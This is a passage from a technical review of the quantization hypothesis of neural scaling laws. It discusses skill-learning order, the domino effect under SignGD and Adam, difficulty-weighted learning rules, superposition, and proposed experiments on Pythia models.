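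When the researchers predicted combined tasks from simple tasks alone, the average error rose in every model, with a mean increase of 13.5 percentage points across models. Combined tasks therefore share something that their parts don't capture. Models may have to learn how to chain steps as a separate skill, which would be another quantum missing from the list of simple tasks.

### Short patterns before long ones

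Language models also learn shorter n-grams (sequences of n tokens) before longer ones, as Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) report in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. Either frequency or difficulty could explain this order.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test whether language models learn simpler statistics first. The researchers counted single tokens, pairs, triples and sequences of four in the Pile, generated random text from each set of counts, and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on it. Text generated from pair counts has realistic pairs but lacks the Pile's longer patterns. A model that predicts from pairs alone does as well on this text as any model can, while one that relies on longer contexts predicts patterns that aren't there. The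 loss should therefore be lowest when the model relies most on pairs. The researchers also trained two small models with a longer learning-rate warm-up to see whether the schedule affected the result.

Grammatical skills may have prerequisites too. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), Chen and colleagues found that during a brief drop in the loss, models trained to fill in missing words develop attention patterns that follow sentence structure. Many grammatical skills could use these patterns, so models may have to learn the patterns first.

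### Skills that are nearly impossible to learn alone

Artificial tasks let researchers vary how subtasks depend on one another while controlling their frequency. *On the creation of narrow AI* extends multitask sparse parity so that some subtasks combine others. In one experiment, four basic subtasks each asked for the parity of 4 of the 64 input bits, and a combined subtask asked for the parity of all 16 of those bits. The five subtasks were equally common, but the networks learned the basic ones first.

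With this mixture, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined subtask within 2 billion examples, and those that did usually needed fewer than 200 million. When the researchers trained on the combined subtask alone, none of the 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples. Training on it alone provided five times as many combined examples as the mixture did, so these networks should have learned it sooner if learning time depended only on frequency.

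This is probably because learning a parity becomes exponentially harder as the number of bits grows. A network with two hidden layers can compute the four basic parities in the first layer and combine them in the second, so it never has to solve the 16-bit problem directly. Networks with one hidden layer were slower and less reliable, which fits this account. But they still did better with the mixture than with the combined subtask alone, so some of the benefit must come from something other than building on an earlier layer's results.

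In a smaller experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning*, a network learned three equally common tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It began to improve on the third task just after it had mastered the other two. That could have happened because four-bit parities are harder, so as a control the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits. Learning that task took much longer, which is good evidence that the network had reused what it learned from the two smaller tasks.

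*On the creation of narrow AI* calls its task "fairly contrived" and leaves open whether real tasks show such strong effects. Language models can probably learn many combined skills more easily, because even a partial skill usually improves some predictions in language, unlike in parity tasks.

### The domino effect

A network can start learning one skill when it finishes learning another, even if the two are unrelated. *Physics of Skill Learning* calls this the domino effect. In one experiment, a network trained on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. It made rapid progress on the rare task only after it finished learning the common one. Overall, the rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, not ten times as long.

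The explanation lies in the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, so the network learns a rare skill slowly from the start. In SignGD, every parameter moves by the same amount, and the gradient determines only the direction. Suppose a common skill contributes +1.0 to a parameter's gradient and a rare skill contributes −0.1. The total is +0.9, so the parameter moves a full step in the direction the common skill requires. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's contribution drops to zero. The total is then −0.1, and the parameter moves just as fast in the direction the rare skill requires.

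Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, behaves like something between plain gradient descent and SignGD. In a simplified simulation with two skills, the delay for the rare skill grew in proportion to its rarity under plain gradient descent and more slowly under Adam. Under SignGD, the rare skill never took more than about twice as long as the common one.

If a model learned skills strictly one after another, the time to learn the skill at rank n would be proportional to n, regardless of the skills' frequencies. In the 2023 parity experiment, the rarest of the 500 subtasks would then have taken 500 times as long as the most common one. The original theory predicts 6,000 times as long, and the measured trend corresponds to about 1,150 times. The domino effect is therefore a plausible reason why rare subtasks were learned sooner than the original theory predicts.

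It also changes the predicted scaling law. The loss exponent for training steps becomes α, the same as for parameters, instead of α/(α+1). This fits the refitted Chinchilla data better, since the two exponents there are nearly equal, but it fits Pythia's low exponents for training steps slightly worse.

But strict succession is unlikely in language, because it requires each skill to be far more common than the next. If the frequency of the kth most common skill falls as k^−1.083, the thousandth skill is only 0.1% more common than the one after it. Thousands of skills would then compete for the same updates, and none would dominate. In the simulations, too, the clear domino pattern held mainly for the first few skills and when frequencies fell steeply.

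For independent skills, the domino effect changes when a network learns each skill, but the network still learns the most common one first. If skills depend on each other, the order itself can change. *Physics of Skill Learning* also simulates a chain in which the network has to learn the rarest skill first because the more common ones depend on it. The researchers built that dependence into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that language has such chains.

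### Demand divided by difficulty

Minniti and colleagues combine frequency and difficulty in one rule in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They define a quantum's demand p as the share of examples that require it, which is close to what the 2023 theory calls use frequency. They derive the learning time as follows:

1. Suppose that moving the parameters in a certain direction builds the missing quantum.
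2. Examples that require the quantum push the parameters in that direction with an average strength s. The remaining examples have no systematic effect.
3. Each training step follows the average gradient, so it moves the parameters by η × p × s in that direction, where η is the learning rate.
4. If the parameters have to move a distance d before the quantum works reliably, learning takes d / (η × p × s) steps.

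They call d/s the conditional complexity, κ. It is high when the parameters have far to go or when the gradient gives little guidance. With a constant learning rate, this gives

T ∝ κ/p

The model next learns the quantum with the highest ratio p/κ. If κ is the same for every quantum, this reduces to the original rule that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency.

The complexity is conditional, meaning it depends on what the model has already learned. Minniti and colleagues give the example of computing x^8. This may be very hard to learn directly, but it is much easier for a network that can already square a number, since squaring three times gives x^8.

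The following invented example has three skills, with learning times in arbitrary units:

| Skill | Demand | Complexity at the start | Learning time at the start | Complexity after B | Learning time after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 15 | 500 | 15 | 500 |
| B | 1.5% | 3 | 200 | – | – |
| C | 1% | 20 | 2,000 | 2 | 200 |

B is half as common as A but five times as easy, so the model learns it first, at time 200. C then becomes ten times as easy and takes at most another 200 units, so the model learns it by time 400. The model learns A, the most common skill, last, at time 500.

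The rule is hard to test in language because nobody can measure κ independently. If a rare skill appears early, a defender of the rule can always say that it must have been easy. In their number-naming network, Minniti and colleagues roughly estimated κ by counting how many groups of parameters took part in learning each candidate quantum. Later candidates tended to have lower ratios of demand to complexity, as the rule predicts, but they describe this count as only a simple proxy.

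The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Under Adam, the domino effect weakens the link between demand and learning time, so the rule may overestimate the delay for rare skills.

### Tests with known difficulty

Minniti and colleagues tested the rule on parity tasks, where they could control both difficulty and demand. In the simplest test, a network learned 64 tasks, each the parity of two bits, with frequencies inversely proportional to rank. The network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

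A perfect frequency order would have given a correlation of −1. The four repetitions, which used new initial parameters or assigned the frequencies to different tasks, also gave weaker correlations, from −0.63 to −0.77. Something besides frequency therefore affected the order, even though the tasks were nominally equally difficult. The tasks drew their bits from a shared pool, so learning one may have made some others easier or harder.

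Another experiment had 60 tasks arranged in a hierarchy. Learning time grew as p^−0.98, where p is the task's frequency. This is close to the predicted p^−1, and closer than the p^−0.81 measured in 2023. At the same frequency, each additional level of the hierarchy made learning take about 14% longer. Five additional levels would nearly double the learning time, about as much as halving the frequency would. This slowdown is mild and doesn't suggest that the network had to learn every level before the next.

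The clearest evidence that the order can change comes from a hierarchy with only two levels. Each "parent" task was a two-bit parity. Each "child" task combined its parent's answer with another two-bit parity, using a logical operation called NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. The researchers kept the functions the same and changed only how often the training data asked for each child:

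| Frequency of child relative to parent | Cases in which the child came first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

When the frequencies were almost equal, the simpler parents were always learned first. When children were five times as common, they were usually learned first despite being harder. The rule predicts the direction of this change, but not the frequency ratio at which the order reverses.

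The reversal also suggests that the network could solve a child task without first working out the parent's answer. If it had needed that answer, it couldn't have learned the child first. At the highest ratio, treating each child as a separate task reproduced the early loss curve with a typical error of 0.07 bits, compared with 0.14 bits when the researchers assumed that each child required its parent. The network probably solved most of the child tasks directly.

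### Changing the order of the training data

A related experiment in language keeps the training text the same and changes its order. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in four orders. One was random. The others sorted passages by the age at which people usually learn the words, by how common the words are in everyday English, or by the variety of verbs. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model in random order and by verb variety.

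To compare the runs, they computed 14 statistics from the parameters of the 14M models at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that divided training into five phases. Runs with different data orders shared the same phases and differed mainly in how long they spent in each. For example, sorting by word frequency kept the model longer in the second phase, while the other two sorted orders kept it longer in the third.

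This suggests that the broad course of training doesn't depend on the order of the text. But the phases describe the model's parameters, not what it can do, so two runs could pass through the same phases and still learn skills in different orders.

Data order affected some abilities. At the end of training, models that had read passages in order of increasing verb variety were about 9 percentage points better, on average, at judging questions like "what did she buy", where the object is missing from its usual place after the verb. The gain was largest in the smallest models and absent at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. All the models had read the same passages, so the total count of examples can't explain these differences.

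Sorting the passages also changed when different kinds of text appeared in training, so linguistic difficulty might not be the cause. The frequency order, which started with rarer words, placed much of the computer code early and much of the general web text late. A skill used mainly in web text would have few examples for most of the run and many near the end. To test the quantization hypothesis this way, researchers would need to track individual skills and count how many useful examples had appeared in each run by the time the model learned each skill.

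### Whether a single ordered list survives

Dependence between skills can be consistent with a list ordered by use. If skill C requires skill B, every use of C is also a use of B. B is therefore used at least as often as C, so a list ranked by total use never puts a skill ahead of one it requires. The simulated chain in which the rarest skill comes first doesn't contradict this, because its frequencies count how often the data tests each skill directly, not the skill's total use.

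The scaling law can also hold when skills form a hierarchy. Suppose each level has twice as many skills as the one above it, and each skill is used 2.12 times less often than a skill one level up. Use frequencies then fall roughly as k^−1.083, as in the original theory. Minniti and colleagues tested this with hierarchical parity tasks whose frequencies they set. The measured exponents for model size were within 6% of the predictions. The exponents for data were off by 10% to 27%, and when the researchers fitted only the later half of each range, the exponents were far too low.

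Differences in difficulty require a larger change to the hypothesis. A common but difficult skill can come after a rarer and easier one, so the list has to be ordered by p/κ instead of p. Since κ changes as the model learns, researchers can't write the whole list in advance. If they knew which skills make which others easier, they could use the rule to find the next skill at each point.

A more serious problem is that a network can learn the same task in more than one way. In the two-level parity experiment, networks learned the same functions in different orders, and probably computed them differently, depending on how often each function appeared in the data. A network that learns a child task directly has a different set of quanta from one that builds it out of the parent task. This conflicts with the claim that models learn quanta in a fixed order, and also with the 2023 claim that the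 prediction problem itself determines the quanta.

We don't know how often such alternatives exist in language. The 22 cases in which a combined task emerged before at least one of its parts could be examples, but they could also come from poorly matched tests. To find out, researchers would have to infer from the training curves which skills depend on which. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes this problem as extremely challenging, and its simulations only do the reverse, computing the curves from known frequencies and dependencies.

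## Can experiments separate discrete skills from smooth improvement?

If difficulty and prerequisites can change the order in which a model learns skills, almost any order is consistent with the quantization hypothesis. Other theories also explain power-law scaling without assuming that models learn in jumps. To choose between the theories, researchers need to find predictions that differ, and few of those concern the mean loss.

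### Finer approximation of a smooth function

In 2020, Sharma and Kaplan proposed that a network approximates a smooth function in ever finer pieces. For a language model, this function would turn a text into probabilities for the next token. The network divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and uses a linear approximation in each. If a region has width s, the error is proportional to s² and the excess loss to s⁴. It takes about s^−d regions to cover a space of d dimensions. If the number of regions grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, the excess loss falls as

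N^(−4/d)

Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 48 dimensions.

This account has no list of skills, and we would expect the loss on most tokens to fall a little with each increase in model size. But where the correct prediction changes sharply between similar texts, the loss could drop abruptly once the regions are small enough to separate those texts, so a single token with an abrupt drop doesn't refute the theory. It would be much harder to reconcile the theory with hundreds of tokens in very different texts, all requiring the same skill, improving at the same model size.

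### Gradual learning in order of frequency

Kernel theories are closer to the quantization hypothesis. A kernel method makes predictions from the similarity between examples, and very wide neural networks can behave like one. The kernel method's prediction is a sum of fixed patterns called modes. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan showed in 2020 that as the amount of data grows, the method learns the largest modes first, and it learns each one gradually.

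Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, analysed a similar process during training. Their network learns to reproduce 1,024 features that occur with power-law frequencies. When the features don't interfere with one another, the share of the loss that remains on feature i after t steps is

e^(−c × p_i × t)

where p_i is the feature's frequency and c is a constant. If all features matter equally and the frequencies fall as i^−(α+1), the mean loss falls as t^(−α/(α+1)). This is exactly the exponent that Michaud and colleagues derived from discrete quanta.

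In this model, every feature improves gradually from the first training step, and rare ones improve more slowly. This differs from discrete learning in how long each transition takes. The loss on a feature falls from 90% to 10% of its starting value over a 22-fold increase in training steps, however common the feature is. In the solvable model by Nam and colleagues, the same drop takes less than a twofold increase for a skill that starts at a thousandth of its full strength.

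If the loss on a token has completed 10% of its fall by step 5,000, it would complete 90% of it at about step 110,000 under gradual learning, but before step 10,000 in the solvable model. Pythia's checkpoints are close enough together to distinguish these cases when the token depends on a single skill, but overlapping transitions could hide the difference when it depends on several.

Abrupt transitions also don't require indivisible skills in the text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites a 2023 finding by Simon and colleagues that self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data, acquire modes in steps. The solvable model learns suddenly because each skill's strength is the product of two trainable numbers, while Chen and colleagues' model has only one trainable number per feature. So the same data could produce abrupt or gradual learning depending on the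 network.

### Crowded representations

Another explanation relies on superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A language model may represent each of more than 50,000 tokens with only a few thousand numbers. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the effect of superposition in a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it.

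With weak superposition, the network represents the most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss depends on the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the quantization hypothesis. Liu and colleagues point out that models based on discrete skills give the same results. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, but the features interfere with one another. The average squared overlap between two features is about 1/m, where m is the network's width, so the loss falls roughly as 1/m. This holds even when the feature frequencies don't follow a power law, although the exponent changes if the frequencies fall off very steeply.

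Liu and colleagues also analysed four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Overlaps in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depended on model size fell as m^−0.91. This is good evidence that crowding matters, but the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the measurements do not identify what drives the loss throughout the network.

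Liu and colleagues don't discuss the loss on individual tokens. But if interference is the main cause, a wider model should improve gradually on all tokens, since no model completely lacks a feature. Pythia's 1B and 1.4B models allow a simple check because they have the same width. If the loss on a token drops between them, less interference from greater width can't be the reason.

Superposition explains the order of learning less well. When Chen and colleagues forced their 1,024 features into fewer dimensions, the network learned common and rare features in parallel, and for much of training the mean loss fell roughly as 1/t. Real language models learn common words well before rare ones, and their loss falls much more slowly. But words are not the same as features, so this is evidence only against a simple version of the account.

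### Why a power law cannot decide

These accounts make overlapping predictions:

| Account | Power law in the mean loss? | Common things first? | Typical loss curve for one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete quanta | Yes | Yes | One or more steps |
| Finer approximation | Yes | Not necessarily | Gradual |
| Kernel modes | Yes, if mode sizes follow one | Yes | Gradual |
| Weak superposition | Yes, if frequencies follow one | Yes | Steps as width grows |
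| Strong superposition | Yes | No, in Chen and colleagues' model | Gradual |

The last column is partly inference, because most of these theories describe features or modes rather than tokens.

More than one account could also be true. Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* treats a dataset as points with random links between similar ones, a process known as percolation. This model produces power-law scaling in two regimes. Near a critical number of links, the points form separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts as a discrete subtask. With more links, one giant cluster dominates, and the network has to approximate a function across it, as Sharma and Kaplan proposed.

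### Whether any result could refute the hypothesis

In his January 2026 essay, Michaud wrote that he knows of no clean experiment that could refute the quantization hypothesis. One reason is that a defender can call any smooth loss curve polygenic, meaning that it reflects many quanta. Another is that Michaud and colleagues predict the order of learning only for "optimally trained" networks, so a defender can blame an unexpected order on the training.

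The word "discrete" has no agreed formal definition. Training changes the parameters in small steps, so almost any transition will look gradual if the checkpoints are close enough together. Researchers would have to decide in advance how short a transition must be to count as discrete, and what to compare its length with.

Minniti and colleagues attempt a formal definition in which a function is a basic unit only if the model acquires it in one coordinated change. This makes the term more precise, but it makes every quantum discrete by definition. A skill that a model learned gradually would either not count as a quantum or count as several. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far their account extends to complex skills that may develop gradually.

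Critics are therefore right that the general idea is unfalsifiable, but its specific versions can be tested. For example, some measurements contradict the predicted relation between the exponents for parameters and data. The rival theories are also somewhat hard to falsify, since a defender of smooth approximation can attribute any abrupt drop to a place where the function is steep.

Even a claim that a task is polygenic can be tested if a theory predicts the individual steps. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. The answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. A network that has learned neither parity can achieve a loss of 0.81 bits at best. One that has learned only the task's own parity can determine the answer half the time and does no better than chance otherwise, for an average loss of 0.5 bits. On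 the task they highlight, the loss leveled off near 0.5 bits, then dropped sharply when the network learned the shared parity.

Nobody can calculate such levels for ordinary text, so a test on it would have to check whether tokens that supposedly share a quantum improve together.

### A weaker hypothesis

Michaud also describes a weaker version, in which models learn only some subtasks discretely. This version is much easier to defend, and the separate clusters that Zhao and colleagues found across random seeds already support it for a few tasks.

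However, the weaker version explains scaling laws only if the discrete subtasks account for a large part of the reducible loss. It would be true whether they accounted for 5% of the improvement or 95%, so a useful study would estimate this share instead of looking for more examples.

The weaker version would also be more informative if it predicted which skills are discrete. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that abrupt learning may come from the difficulty of finding the few earlier positions that matter. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. The loss fell in jumps, and they traced one jump to two attention heads learning which positions to attend to for a single output bit. When they biased the heads towards the correct positions, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost instantly.

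If language works the same way, experiments could test the prediction that models learn skills that require a new attention pattern abruptly, and facts that fit an existing pattern more gradually.

### Hundreds of runs at each model size

Training many copies of a model from different seeds would show whether the losses on a given token form two clusters. A single cluster that moved steadily lower as models grew would count against a discrete skill on that token. The ten Pythia runs at each of the smaller sizes are too few to study rare outcomes. If 5% of runs learn a skill, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten will learn it, while a set of 200 runs would include about ten that do.

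Zhao and colleagues came closest to this design, with 200 to 250 runs per size on artificial tasks. One addition run could take up to six hours on an A100 processor, so 200 runs could take up to 50 days of processor time. The quantization hypothesis is mainly about loss on text like the training text, where runs may differ less. For example, even the one-layer models that failed Zhao and colleagues' test of longer sums were perfect on sums of the trained lengths. The experiment with exam questions is more relevant in this respect, because similar questions were in the training data.

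Polygenic tokens, which depend on several quanta, would limit even a very large experiment. Suppose a token depends on ten quanta, each run has an even chance of learning each one, and each lowers the loss by half a bit. The token's loss could then take eleven values across runs, and a little noise would merge them into one cluster.

Comparing losses on different tokens across training runs could help. If two such tokens shared one quantum, their losses would have a correlation of about 0.1. With 200 runs, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.07, so researchers would have to combine many pairs of tokens or train many more models. They would also have to account for some runs being better at everything.

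### Removing or inserting a unit

If a proposed unit is a real module, removing it should raise the loss on tokens whose prediction depends on it and leave other tokens nearly unchanged. Widespread damage would be evidence against a separable module. Overlap between features doesn't necessarily invalidate the test, since in a model with 512 dimensions, such as the 70M Pythia model, removing one feature's direction would typically weaken another feature by only about 0.2%. Backup components, like those in the induction circuit, are a greater problem because they can compensate for the removed unit.

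Researchers have tried parts of this test. Minniti and colleagues found that performance fell substantially when they deleted signals between units, but they did this in the network they had built to imitate the original. Gurnee and colleagues saw selective damage in a large language model when they removed its representation of line length. Because that representation is continuous, the damage is evidence that the model has a separable part, but not that learning was all-or-nothing.

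Researchers could test whether a model learns a unit in one step or gradually by removing the same unit at successive checkpoints. If the model learned it in one step, removal should have almost no effect before the loss drops and should return the loss to its earlier level afterwards. An effect that grew slowly would favour gradual learning.

Baherwani and colleagues tried the reverse. For each prompt, they took the first Pythia checkpoint that gave the correct answer and copied some of its attention patterns into the previous checkpoint. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the jump in the correct token's probability, and copying those of more heads had a larger effect. The patterns therefore help cause the jump, but they are spread over many heads.

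Each copied pattern belonged to a particular prompt, so copying it doesn't show that one unit serves many tokens. Researchers could instead copy the heads' parameters and check whether other prompts that need the same skill also improve, and whether unrelated ones stay the same.

### Forecasting when a model will learn

Predicting before training when a model will acquire each skill would make the results harder to explain away. Nam and colleagues' predictions for parity tasks and Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads do this only in part. Nobody seems to have published forecasts for many separate skills before training a language model.

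Researchers could start by inserting invented facts into ordinary training text at known frequencies. Under both discrete quanta and gradual modes, a fact ten times rarer should take ten times as long to learn, so correctly predicting the timing would not distinguish the two, though it would count against the parallel learning in Chen and colleagues' crowded network. To distinguish them, researchers would also have to predict how long each transition lasts, such as whether it spans a twofold or a 22-fold increase in training steps.

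Using invented facts solves the problem of estimating use frequency, but it doesn't test general procedures, which may be the skills most likely to appear abruptly. Forecasts for those procedures would still need independent estimates of use frequency and difficulty.
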